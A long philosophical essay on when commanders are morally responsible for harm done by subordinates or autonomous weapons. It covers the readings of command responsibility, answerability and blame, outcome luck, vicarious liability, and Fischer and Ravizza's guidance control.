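# Moral responsibility in virtue of command: when superiors answer for harm done by subordinates or machines

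## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Moral responsibility in virtue of command is the responsibility a person may bear for harm because they had authority over whoever, or whatever, did it. Philosophers discuss it mostly in connection with war, but it also arises for police chiefs and hospital managers, and more recently for officers who send out autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person approving each attack. A *superior* is anyone with authority to direct another's conduct, and a *subordinate* is anyone under that authority. *Command* is the position that carries the authority and, usually, some actual power to make people act. In several of the hard cases, someone has the authority without the power, or the reverse.

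Suppose an officer orders a patrol to shoot a prisoner who, as everyone present can see, is unarmed and has surrendered. One soldier shoots and kills the prisoner while the others stand by. Nobody has threatened the soldier, who could have refused. The soldier is plainly to blame. What, if anything, is the officer responsible for?

### The order, the death and the killing

The officer most clearly answers for the order itself, since he decided to give it and no other person's decision came in between. Most people would say he also answers for the death, because the order's purpose was to bring it about. A stronger claim is that he answers for the soldier's act of killing as well. This act is distinct from the death, since a prisoner can die without anyone killing him, for example from a snakebite. Killing is something a person does for reasons, and we would ordinarily expect that person to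 have to defend it.

Philosophers disagree about how far along this line responsibility extends. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) illustrates the disagreement with a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and Omar freely decides to take revenge and shoots Mouzone. Some philosophers would hold Stringer responsible only for passing on the information. Others would hold him responsible for the death, or for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone. Blomberg holds him responsible for the killing itself, but sees no substantive disagreement with someone who considers Stringer just as blameworthy for the outcome that Omar killed. Stringer has no authority over Omar, so whatever command contributes to a superior's responsibility must be additional to what Stringer already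 has.

Much of the disagreement stems from the difference between what people control directly and what they control indirectly. A person directly controls decisions and, on most views, bodily movements. Blomberg calls responsibility for these "basic". Responsibility for anything else is derivative, meaning that it rests on responsibility for something closer to the person's direct control. Under a principle from Carolina Sartorio, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and the person knew or should have known enough about X's likely consequences. If X is the order and Y is the prisoner's death, the officer appears to be responsible for the death. This assumes that an order can cause a death even when a free person's choice comes between them, which can be disputed.

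### Three ways to read "in virtue of command"

The phrase "in virtue of command" is ambiguous. On one reading, which we can call the *position reading*, holding the post is enough. The commander need not have ordered the harm, known of it or been able to stop it. The U.S. Army's regulation on command policy, *AR 600–20* (2025), makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Commanders who assign parts of this responsibility to subordinates still keep the overall responsibility. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener 2022) describes and criticises a philosophical version proposed by Champagne and Tonkens. They hold that a sufficiently senior person who takes charge of autonomous weapons accepts blame in advance for whatever those weapons do, even if that acceptance is the person's only connection to the harm.

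On the *control reading*, a superior's post matters morally only because of the control it gives its holder. Soldiers tend to carry out an officer's orders, so an officer can bring about or prevent things that a bystander cannot. Rank is usually good evidence of this control.

The *supervision reading* holds that an officer who accepts command takes on duties to watch over, train and correct subordinates, and is blameworthy for neglecting them. The U.S. Army regulation also includes these duties, repeating a federal statute that requires commanding officers to be vigilant in inspecting the conduct of everyone under their command and to correct those guilty of "dissolute and immoral practices". John Martin Fischer, in his chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), calls duties of this kind role-responsibility, and points out that failing in them does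 not always make a person blameworthy. His example is a philosopher whom the dean forces at gunpoint to become head of department. Arranging the courses is now her job, but she is presumably not to blame if she leaves it undone. Similar cases can arise in armies, since officers are sometimes conscripts.

In the original case the three readings give the same answer, because the officer held the post, used it to get the prisoner killed and had a duty to protect him. In other cases their answers differ. Suppose the patrol stopped listening to the officer weeks ago, and the soldier shoots on the word of a popular corporal. On the position reading the officer is still responsible, but on the control reading the corporal is, because the soldier obeys him even though he has no authority to give the order. Or suppose the officer knows that this patrol beat two prisoners the week before, but gives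 no order and goes to bed. The supervision reading then gives the strongest grounds for holding the officer responsible, while the control reading applies only so far as an order to leave the prisoner alone would have worked. If the officer had no warning and had trained and supervised the patrol well, only the position reading would make the officer responsible for the death, simply for being in charge.

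The supervision reading does not settle whether the neglectful officer is to blame only for the neglect or also for the death. Fischer thinks that someone who has a duty to prevent something and intentionally fails to do so is arguably responsible for the thing itself, even if they did not help cause it, though he notes that others would say the omission was a cause.

### Looking back, and answering for what happened

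Responsibility here means responsibility for something that has already happened. On Blomberg's definition, a person is morally responsible for something if they stand in such a relation to it that blame would be appropriate if it was bad and praise if it was good. People also use the word for obligations, which exist before anything has gone wrong, as when they call an officer "responsible for the prisoners" and mean that the officer has to make sure the prisoners are fed. Causing something is not the same as being morally responsible for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it.

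Legal liability is also distinct from moral responsibility, and either can exist without the other. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives English examples of both. Someone who carelessly breaks another person's vase is morally responsible for the damage but not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. A court can also convict a person of being drunk in a highway even though the police carried him there. International law has its own tests for convicting superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes, and a verdict under it does not settle whether the superior was morally to blame.

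Duff separates having to answer for harm from being to blame for it, two stages of moral responsibility that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Suppose someone comes home to find their car badly damaged, and a neighbour admits to having driven into it. The owner should not blame the neighbour straight away, but can demand an explanation and fairly complain if the neighbour shrugs and walks off. The neighbour may have swerved to miss a child, which would justify the damage, or the steering may have failed on a car the neighbour had maintained properly, which would excuse it. Either reply would avert blame without denying that the neighbour did the damage and owed the owner an explanation. But if somebody else was driving, or the neighbour was unconscious from an unforeseeable fit, the neighbour would have nothing to answer for.

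A person is *answerable* for what happened when it is proper to call on them to explain and justify it. They are *blameworthy* when they are a proper target of blame, such as resentment from others or their own guilt. Duff holds that answerability creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer removes.

Philosophers disagree about how far answerability extends. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener holds in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the driver is blameless but still owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and it was not enough. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks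 people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. He does not count the driver as answerable for the accident, because nothing was wrong with the driver's judgement.

In a variation on the prisoner case, the officer picks a steady soldier as guard, gives him clear instructions to keep the prisoner safe, and learns in the morning that the soldier has shot the prisoner. The prisoner's family want to know why that soldier was on guard. On Kiener's condition, the officer is answerable for the death if choosing the guard counts as a cause of it. On Shoemaker's view, the officer might not be answerable for the death, but would at least have to answer for the choice of guard, because it reflected the officer's judgement. Neither view implies that the officer is to blame. The Army's sweeping sentence about commanders is much easier to accept as a claim about who must answer than as a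 claim about who deserves resentment. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that philosophers have generally paid too much attention to blame and too little to the more basic matter of accounting for oneself, and this complaint has some force in the case of command.

### Control and knowledge

The officer is usually considered blameworthy, as well as answerable, only if two conditions are met. Under the *control condition*, a person is responsible for something only if it was suitably under that person's control. Under the *epistemic condition*, the person must have known, or could fairly have been expected to know, what was at stake. Duff illustrates both with a visitor who smashes a Ming vase. The visitor is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it, because he lacked control, or if he opened a door into the vase just after someone had put it there,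 because he didn't know about it.

Philosophers disagree about what "suitably" means in the control condition. One tradition says control includes the power to make things go differently. Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue for a weaker requirement, guidance control, which concerns how an act or outcome actually came about. The difference matters for commanders, because an officer may have had no power to save the prisoner if a dozen others stood ready to give the same order. A minority of philosophers reject the control condition and hold people responsible for whatever expresses their evaluative outlook.

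The epistemic condition has several parts. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John would seem to need some awareness of what he was doing, of its moral significance and of its likely consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. Philosophers also disagree about how specific his beliefs must be. On a strict view he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while on a looser one it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. This difference matters a great deal when a general tells a subordinate to "deal with" a village and does not ask how, though it hardly matters when an officer says "shoot the prisoner".

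Ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. John may have thought the button was a light switch because he threw away the instruction booklet or walked past the warning sign. Holly Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act". If John is to blame for the lapse, he may be derivatively to blame for what he then did in ignorance. A commander who tells the staff to stop sending reports about prisoners is in much the same position.

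Knowledge and control are each only a partial ground of responsibility. A radio operator who hears the order go out knows what is about to happen but may have no way to stop it. An officer who passes on a coded instruction without knowing what it means may control whether a prisoner dies and still be innocent. Having both may not be enough either, because Blomberg's list of sufficient conditions also includes a capacity for moral feeling and motives that are the person's own and not the product of manipulation. Even a very good argument that a commander had control over some harm therefore establishes only that one condition of responsibility is met.

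### Luck in how things turn out

Suppose two officers, with the same intent, each order a soldier to shoot a prisoner. One soldier shoots and kills his prisoner. The other fires, but his prisoner stumbles, the bullet misses, and the prisoner escapes. Neither officer had any control over the stumble. Is the officer whose prisoner died more to blame?

Philosophers use *outcome luck*, or resultant luck, to mean luck in the results for which people judge someone. It conflicts with the Control Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes as the principle that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. This seems to imply that we should not assess two people differently if they differ only in ways outside their control. Yet most people blame murderers more than attempted murderers,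 and American law generally punishes murderers more.

One way out is to say that people are responsible only for their intentions or acts of will, never for results. Adam Smith held something like this, and Andrew Khoury defends a version today. On this view, both officers are equally to blame, and for the same thing, because they willed the same thing. Thomas Nagel replies that luck also affects what people will. Whether someone forms the intention to have a prisoner shot depends on character and circumstances that the person did not choose. A man just as callous as the two officers may have spent the war in a supply depot with nobody to give such an order to. If luck cancels responsibility for everything it affects, it cancels responsibility for intentions too, and there may be nothing left to assess.

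Michael Zimmerman's proposal is more moderate. The officer whose order led to a death is responsible for more things, because the death is one of them, but is not more blameworthy. This fits the command case rather well. It explains why the dead prisoner's family have a claim against one officer that nobody has against the other, without implying that a stumble makes the other officer a better person. Those who fully accept outcome luck will say that the proposal still leaves something out, because a completed killing seems to them to increase the degree of blame as well as the number of things the officer is responsible for.

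Which of these positions we accept affects how much an account of command must explain. If only the will counts, we can judge how blameworthy the officer is from the order and the state of mind behind it, whether the soldier obeyed, refused or missed. If results count, either by adding to what the officer is to blame for or by making the officer more blameworthy, we must also determine which of the order's many consequences the officer is responsible for.

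## Whether holding command is enough by itself

Armed forces often write as if holding command were enough to make someone responsible. The current U.S. Army regulation, *Army Command Policy* (2026), still makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. In Australian doctrine, as Behm quotes it in *War Crimes* (2025), to command is "to assume responsibility for taking and saving human lives". Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, takes U.S. Navy Regulations to mean that a commanding officer's responsibility is absolute. The Navy relieves a captain of command even if she was asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently caused a collision.

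The best argument for the position reading runs roughly as follows:

1. People who take command do so voluntarily, knowing that the post carries responsibility for everything the unit does.
2. Anyone who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a responsibility has it.
3. The responsibility that goes with command includes being to blame for the unit's wrongs.

If all three premises are true, holding command is enough by itself for blame. Defenders of the argument can support the last premise by pointing to resignations and dismissals, since it would be odd to expect a blameless person to leave.

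### What commanders accept

Many commanders never chose the post. Some are conscripts, and others are next in line when a commander dies or is absent. Under the Army's regulation, the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit then normally takes over, with priority running from officers down to privates. In an emergency, the senior person at the scene takes charge of whoever is there. A corporal in that position may have had no time to consider what the job involves.

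If we restrict the argument to volunteers, it depends on what they agreed to. The Army's sweeping sentence about commanders' responsibility comes from a paragraph about delegation, and it prevents a commander from disowning a problem because a deputy was handling it. For war crimes, the regulation has a much narrower legal test. Commanders are responsible for those they commit or order, and for those they knew or should have known about and took no action to prevent, stop or punish. An officer who read both passages before accepting command of a company would have little reason to think she was agreeing to be guilty of every murder committed in it.

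The practice of removing commanders supports the argument less than it seems to. Under the same regulation, a senior commander can relieve a subordinate commander after losing confidence in their ability to command. The reasons may include misconduct, poor judgement, or an inability to complete assigned duties, and this last need not be anyone's fault. The decision is mainly about who should command from now on. Filler himself says that leaders are not punished for every failure, and that they lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. If so, the sleeping captain loses her ship because the collision is evidence of how she trained the watch. If an inquiry found that she had trained it very well, the Navy might still replace her to restore confidence, but it would be hard to say what she was to blame for.

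In 2023 the journalist Chris Masters reported that General Angus Campbell, then chief of the Australian Defence Force, had tried to return a medal he received for commanding Australian operations in the Middle East in 2011. An official inquiry had by then found credible evidence that Australian soldiers had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. The defence minister reportedly declined the offer. Behm thinks the offer might reasonably be taken as accepting some responsibility, and some liability, for crimes that may have happened while Campbell was in command.

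A commander can consistently disown what his troops do wrong if he also gives up credit for what they achieve. This answers what seems to me the most appealing thought behind the position reading, raised by the medal, that it looks like cheating to accept honours for the troops' achievements while disowning their wrongs. A general who was in hospital while his staff planned and won a battle does not deserve personal credit for it, even if custom puts his name on the victory. Someone who thinks this way can return a medal because it honours a force that did not deserve it, without confessing to any wrongdoing.

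### Rank without power, and power without rank

Suppose Captain Reyes takes command of a company, and an hour later a patrol she has never met kills a prisoner. She cannot reach the patrol, and nobody has told her that it is holding anyone. Her predecessor, who ignored earlier beatings, has already left for home. On the position reading, Reyes is to blame for the killing because she commands the company.

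The Army's regulation sensibly makes a successor responsible for all orders in force. If her predecessor had left a written order to take no prisoners, Reyes would have had to find it and cancel it, and she might be to blame if she spent the hour unpacking instead. But there was no such order, and she neglected nothing. If the handover had been delayed until seven o'clock, she would not have been to blame on the position reading, although her conduct, knowledge and character would have been the same. So holding the post is not enough for blame. Giving up the post does not remove blame either, since her predecessor may well be to blame for a killing that took place after he handed over.

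In the second case, a government appoints Colonel Brandt to command a militia to make it look lawful. The militiamen salute Brandt but take their instructions from somebody else. He orders them to release their prisoners, and they shoot the prisoners instead. Brandt has the authority but none of the power that normally goes with it, and he used the authority in the right way. But if he stays on for the salary, knowing that his name protects the militia from investigation, he is to blame for lending it his name, and perhaps for killings that the protection made possible. He would be to blame for what he chose to do, and a lawyer who protected the militia in the same way without holding any rank would be open to the same criticism.

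The militiamen obey Weiss, who founded the militia but no longer has a post in it. Over dinner, Weiss remarks that he is tired of feeding prisoners, knowing what his listeners will do. He seems at least as blameworthy as an officer who gives a formal order, so a post is not necessary for blame either. A defender of the position reading might reply that Weiss is the militia's real commander, but "commander" then means someone whom people obey, which is the control reading. Similarly, courts applying international criminal law consider whether a superior had effective control, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish crimes.

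Holding a post still matters in these cases because it gives people duties. Reyes, unlike a captain in the next company, has to find out what happened to the prisoner and tell the family. Brandt has a duty to report the killings that he would not have as a visitor to the camp. The Army itself distinguishes rank from command, since a chaplain may be a major but may not exercise command. Much of what looks like blame for holding a post is really blame for neglecting its duties.

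### Vicarious liability and vicarious guilt

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard explanation of why the last premise fails. On his account, a harm is someone's fault if that person did it or contributed substantially to it, the contributing conduct was faulty, and the faulty part of the conduct led to the harm. An officer who falsified the fuel accounts was at fault, but if the accounts had nothing to do with the prisoner's death, the death was not his fault. *Liability*, by contrast, means that others may make a person pay, accept punishment or put things right. A rule or an agreement can make someone liable who was not at fault. For example, someone who guarantees a friend's loan is liable if the friend defaults, despite having done nothing wrong.

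Employers' liability works this way. A delivery firm may have to pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if the firm hired and trained the driver with great care. But even vicarious liability does not cover "everything their command does". Geistfeld (2024) explains that under American common law, employers are vicariously liable only for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which courts determine by looking at the type of work and the employee's motive. If the driver stops on his round to beat up a rival, the firm will usually not have to pay.

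Feinberg held that although liability can be vicarious, "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". Blomberg points out that Feinberg means fault here, not the feeling of guilt. Liability and fault also call for different kinds of justification. A rule that makes one person liable for another's conduct may be worth having if it compensates victims or makes people more careful, but not if it does neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* observes that vicarious punishment among shipmates lowers morale and usually fails to achieve its goals. That is a good reason to stop punishing sailors for what other sailors did, but it has no bearing on whether a particular sailor was at fault.

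In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), the Welsh philosopher Hywel D. Lewis treats it as an especially certain principle of ethics that nobody can be responsible for the conduct of another. In a burglary involving an informant, two thieves, someone who covers their escape and a receiver of stolen goods, he counts several crimes, with each person guilty in proportion to their own part. He also argues that a prime minister who declares himself ready to "take the blame" for his chief of staff cannot morally do so. The prime minister can accept the consequences, as the system of government may require, and we think better of him for doing so when this harms his career. He would be morally responsible if he had encouraged the chief of staff's policy or were protecting a colleague for personal reasons, but only for his own encouragement or protection.

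Our admiration for the prime minister proves little, because we also admire guilty people who own up. Lewis argues more convincingly that if guilt could pass between people, we could become morally worse because of what somebody else chose to do, which he finds preposterous. People who accept outcome luck may not be convinced, since they already think an officer can be more to blame because a bullet hit, even though that was outside the officer's control. But that officer had given a murderous order, and luck affected how it turned out. Reyes gave no such order and was not negligent, so there is no wrong of hers whose outcome luck could affect. So someone can accept outcome luck and still agree with Lewis about her.

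Lewis's principle has drawbacks. He also holds that people are morally guilty only of conduct they considered wrong, which would acquit a commander who carelessly never thought about his prisoners. And he would hold an officer who orders a shooting responsible only for giving the order, not for the soldier's act. We can reject vicarious guilt without going this far. Blomberg agrees with Feinberg but still thinks one person can be to blame for another's free act, as long as the blame rests on the first person's own conduct and attitudes.

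A more radical opponent would deny that blame requires fault at all. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) challenges the principle that people are blameworthy only where they are at fault, and proposes an account of criminal liability based on relationships. The appeal is easiest to see in families, where parents may feel guilty about an adult child's crime that they did nothing to cause. A commander who has lived and fought with a unit for two years might have a comparable relationship with it, but Reyes, after an hour in command, does not. If guilt depends on relationships, the length and closeness of the bond should affect how guilty a commander is, and a formal appointment would still not be enough by itself.

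### What a post does bring with it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the term *role responsibility* for the duties attached to a post. He illustrated the different senses of "responsible" with a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The captain had his duty before he sailed, but his blame for the loss depends on what he did. The position reading is most tempting when we move from the duty to the blame without noticing the difference.

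Role responsibility still matters a great deal to the blame that commanders can incur. Steven Green was an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl in Iraq and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Schieman writes in *The Soldier's Share* that Green had already told a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman blames the unit's leaders for leaving him on duty, and holds that this blame is more or less independent of Green's own. Their posts made it their job to keep him away from civilians, but Schieman blames them because they were warned and did not act. A lieutenant who had joined the battalion that morning would have held a post in the same chain of command but would not have ignored any warnings.

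Holding a post can also make someone answerable when they have neglected nothing. Behm compares command to running a system. A commander can't control whether one vehicle breaks down, but has to answer for it if the whole supply system fails. Something similar may be true of crimes. After a single murder by a soldier who had given no sign of trouble, the commander owes an account of how the unit selected and supervised him, and that account may be a good one. After a dozen murders in different platoons, "I had no idea" is a much weaker answer, because a commander is supposed to have ways of finding out. The number of crimes makes an innocent explanation less likely, though it is not itself a fault in the commander.

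Some of what commanders feel after a crime is *agent-regret*, which is different from blame or a duty to answer. Bernard Williams used the term for the regret people feel about what they themselves have done, even when they could not have avoided it. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child. Anyone might regret the death, but the driver regrets having killed the child and will probably want to do something to make up for it. We would think less of him if he got over it quickly. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes a real case, in which a driver named Strauss hit and killed a classmate. The police found that he was not at fault, and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades because he had driven down a certain road and someone had died.

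Williams thought that people could feel agent-regret only about their own actions or, at most, actions in which they saw themselves as participants. An officer who carefully chose a guard, and learns that the guard has shot the prisoner, can feel it about the choice. Reyes, who chose nobody, is closer to what *Feeling Responsible* calls an affiliated onlooker, a third party who does not meet the usual conditions for responsibility but feels implicated because of a social connection with the person who did the harm. The feeling does not show that either officer is to blame. We would comfort both of them by saying that it was not their fault, but it would be strange to say that to someone who had ordered the killing.

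### Agreeing to be responsible

David Enoch accepts that agent-regret is often appropriate, but thinks Williams drew the wrong conclusions from it. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), he argues that people can make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for things at the edge of their agency, such as what their child or their country has done. They are not responsible beforehand, but they may have a duty to take responsibility. Doing so means taking on obligations to explain, apologise and make amends, but it does not put them at fault. (Fischer and Ravizza use "taking responsibility" differently, to mean coming to see oneself as the source of one's own behaviour.)

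Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, objects that this act of will is sometimes unnecessary. In one example, Alex's teenage daughter commits an armed robbery for which Alex is not to blame. Enoch would say that Alex ought to take on an obligation to apologise to the victims. Goetze thinks that people in such positions may already have the obligation, and suggests testing this by imagining that the person refuses and asking what we would criticise. If we would criticise them for not apologising, rather than for failing to take on a duty to apologise, then they already had the duty.

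The answer for commanders probably depends on whether they are still in post. If a serving colonel says that a murder by one of his soldiers has nothing to do with him, we criticise him for not investigating and not facing the family. His post gave him those duties, and he does not need to accept them again. Enoch's account better fits a general who retired ten years before the crimes came to light. She might offer to give evidence and meet the relatives, and so commit herself to something that nobody could have demanded of her as a commander before she offered.

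In 2015, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a senior person accept blame in advance for harm done by autonomous weapons. They wanted to avoid a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible for it. They describe the arrangement as an exchange, in which the person gets the prestige of high office and in return accepts responsibility for events they cannot predict. Kiener argued in a 2022 reply that a commander cannot take on liability to blame in this way. He thinks a person can become answerable by saying so, much as people give permission by consenting, and can do this before or after the harm.

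Kiener seems right about where the limit lies. Suppose two commanders send out identical weapons after the same thorough checks. One signs a statement accepting all blame for what the weapon does, while the other's army has no such form. Each weapon then kills a family because of an error that nobody could have foreseen. It is hard to believe that the commander who signed deserves more resentment than the one who did not. If the weapons were too unpredictable to use, both commanders would be to blame for using them, whether or not they had signed anything. Filler holds that those who authorise a system they cannot reliably understand are culpable because they disregarded their obligation to minimise harm.

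Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the commander who signed has no right to complain about being punished, because she agreed to it. Her agreement does make the punishment less unfair. But the same would be true of a man who volunteered to serve his brother's prison sentence, and he would not become guilty of his brother's crime. Signing can make the commander liable without making her guilty, and Feinberg already allowed liability to pass from one person to another.

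Authorising a particular act is different from accepting whatever may happen. Blomberg mentions David Atenasio's view that a person is responsible for another's action only if they have authorised the other to act on their behalf. A landlord who authorises an agent to threaten tenants in his name has himself done something wrong, and the tenants may resent him for the threats. Reyes has not authorised anyone to kill prisoners, and taking over the company does not count as doing so.

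Another risk of accepting responsibility afterwards is that it can shield someone who is more to blame. Susan Wolf, whom Goetze discusses, thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility generously when it is unclear how far our responsibility extends. Goetze is sympathetic but thinks that fully blaming oneself in such cases is too much, and describes an employee who accepts blame for a boss's failures out of fear or servile loyalty. In an army, a colonel who publicly takes the blame for a massacre may be protecting the general who ordered it, and people are less likely to keep asking questions when the gesture looks noble.

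*Responsibility beyond Control* allows that people can take responsibility for bringing about things still beyond their control, but asks whether they can take on too much. A commander who promises a village that no civilian will be hurt gives the villagers a new claim on her. If she knew she could not keep the promise, and families stayed in the village because of it, she may be to blame for what happened to them, because she was reckless to accept that responsibility and they relied on her doing so.

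Otherwise, accepting responsibility makes a commander blameworthy only if she fails in the duties it creates. If she agreed to answer for a weapon and then refuses to meet its victims' families, she is to blame for refusing. She is in much the same position if she meets them but can say only that she signed a form. The families want to know why the weapon fired and whether it will happen again, so an officer who agrees to answer for it also needs access to its records and enough authority to order an investigation.

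## Guidance control of what happens through other people

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, think a person can be responsible for an outcome that was going to happen whatever they did, provided that it came about in the right way. This matters to commanders because "somebody else would have given the order" is one of the most common excuses for having given it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore reject the general rule that commanders are to blame only for what they could have prevented. The case of Captain Reyes, who took over her company an hour before one of its patrols killed a prisoner, suggests such a rule, because she could not have prevented the killing and that seems a good reason not to blame her.

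### Two cars and an assassin

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains guidance control by describing two cars. He wants to turn right in the first car and steers it that way. The car works properly, so it would have gone left if he had decided to go left. The second car has a hidden fault that would make it turn right in exactly the same way if he tried to steer it in any other direction. He doesn't know about the fault, but he wants to turn right and steers normally, so the fault doesn't affect the turn.

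In both cars the driver has *guidance control*, which lies in how he actually steers. Only in the first does he also have *regulative control*, the power to make the car go somewhere else. The two usually go together, so people rarely need to distinguish them. In a footnote, Fischer replaces the fault with a driving instructor who has dual controls and would have turned the car right if the driver had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. This version is closer to a chain of command, where the obstacle to a different outcome is often another person.

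The car examples distinguish two kinds of control but don't establish which kind blame requires. Fischer and Ravizza address that question with a case they call *Assassin*. Sam tells his friend Jack that he is going to murder the mayor, whose progressive taxes he dislikes. Nobody has hypnotised or threatened Sam. Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam may waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain. If Sam showed any sign of backing out, the device would make him decide to kill the mayor and then do it. Sam never wavers, and he shoots the mayor for his own reasons while the device only monitors him.

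Sam could not have done otherwise, but he seems as much to blame as he would have been without the device. Philosophers call cases like this Frankfurt-type cases, after Harry Frankfurt, who published the first in 1969. If the usual judgement about Sam is right, blame for an action requires guidance control but not regulative control.

### What guidance control of an action requires

On the account that Fischer and Ravizza developed during the 1990s, an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The "mechanism" is whatever process produces the action. Sam's was ordinary deliberation, whereas electrical stimulation by Jack's device would have been a mechanism of a different type. To judge Sam, we hold fixed the type of mechanism that actually operated and ask how it would have worked in other circumstances, and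 we leave the device out because it wasn't part of that mechanism.

Responsiveness to reasons has two parts, and Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out the exact conditions for each in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons. It requires possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has, and recognises, sufficient reason to do otherwise. These scenarios must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. *Reactivity* is the capacity to turn reasons into choices and actions. It requires only one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and does otherwise for that reason.

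Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless we can make sense of this pattern, we should doubt that she is responsible for buying the ticket, even though she can recognise some reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza require a whole pattern of recognising reasons but only one instance of acting on them, which may seem odd. *Strong* responsiveness would instead require the agent to recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. But weak-willed and wicked people often fail to act on sufficient reasons, and we don't usually excuse them for it. An officer who knows that he should spare a prisoner and has him shot anyway would fail the strong test simply because he behaved badly. Fischer and Ravizza defend the weaker requirement by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece",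 so that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Several critics reject this, and Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer now thinks the basic theory can survive without it.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. According to *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006), people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually as they grow up. They come to believe that their choices and movements affect the world, and that they are fair targets for praise, resentment and the like because of what they choose and do. Most people acquire these beliefs about their ordinary reasoning, but Sam presumably never acquired them about decisions that a device produced in his brain. The killing would therefore not have been under his guidance control if the device had caused it.

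### From an act to its outcome

An officer who gives an order usually only speaks, and people blame him mainly for what happens next. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility for Consequences*, make a similar point about the captain of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez. He was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people were at least as interested in whether he was responsible for the tanker's oil slick.

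"Outcome" can mean a particular event or a state of affairs. The mayor's being shot is a particular event, which Fischer and Ravizza call a consequence-particular. If Jack's device had brought about the shooting, it would have been a different event, because its causal history would have been different. *That the mayor is shot* is a state of affairs, which they call a consequence-universal, and it would have been the case whether or not the device had intervened. The consequence-universal is the harder case, because Sam could not have prevented it.

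Peter van Inwagen held that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, which implies that Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor was shot. Robert Heinaman proposed instead that people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that at least partly explains it. This gives a better answer about Sam but a bad one about a case called *Missile*. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan, who had nothing to do with the launch, cannot make it miss the city, but she uses a weapon to deflect it to a less populous part. Joan may be responsible for the fact that one district was hit and not another, but it is hard to believe that she is responsible for the fact that Washington was bombed.

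To give the right answer in both cases, Fischer and Ravizza divide the path to an outcome into two stages. Suppose an agent S does A through a mechanism of type M, and A causes an outcome C through a process of type P. The sequence is *responsive* if and only if there is some other action, A\*, such that:

1. there is a possible scenario in which an M-type mechanism operates, S has reason to do A\*, and S does A\*; and
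2. C would not come about if S did A\*, a P-type process took place, and no triggering events happened except those that actually did.

The first condition concerns the agent, and the second requires the process to be *sensitive to action*. A *triggering event* is one that would start a causal chain leading to the outcome. It can be another person's action or a natural event, such as lightning that burns down a house. To be responsible for the outcome, the agent must also have the relevant knowledge, and must not have brought the outcome about only because they believed it could not be prevented.

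The 1992 paper required only weak responsiveness at the first stage, meaning one scenario in which the agent would respond to a reason to do otherwise. The 1998 book, as quoted in Clarke's *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (2011), is more demanding, because the agent must recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, some of them moral. It also refers to bodily movements instead of actions, and limits the excluded triggering events to those between the movement and the outcome. The second stage is otherwise much the same.

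In *Assassin*, Sam's ordinary deliberation could have led him to put the gun down if he had had a good enough reason. If he had done so, and Jack's device had stayed inactive as it actually did, the mayor would have lived. The sequence is therefore responsive, and Sam is responsible for the fact that the mayor was killed. In *Missile*, Joan's deliberation is also responsive, but Elizabeth's launch really happened, so we hold it fixed. The missile hits Washington whatever Joan does, so the process is not sensitive to her action. The cases differ because Jack's device was only a possible cause of the mayor's death, while the missile was already on its way. The ability to prevent the outcome can't explain the difference, since neither Sam nor Joan had it.

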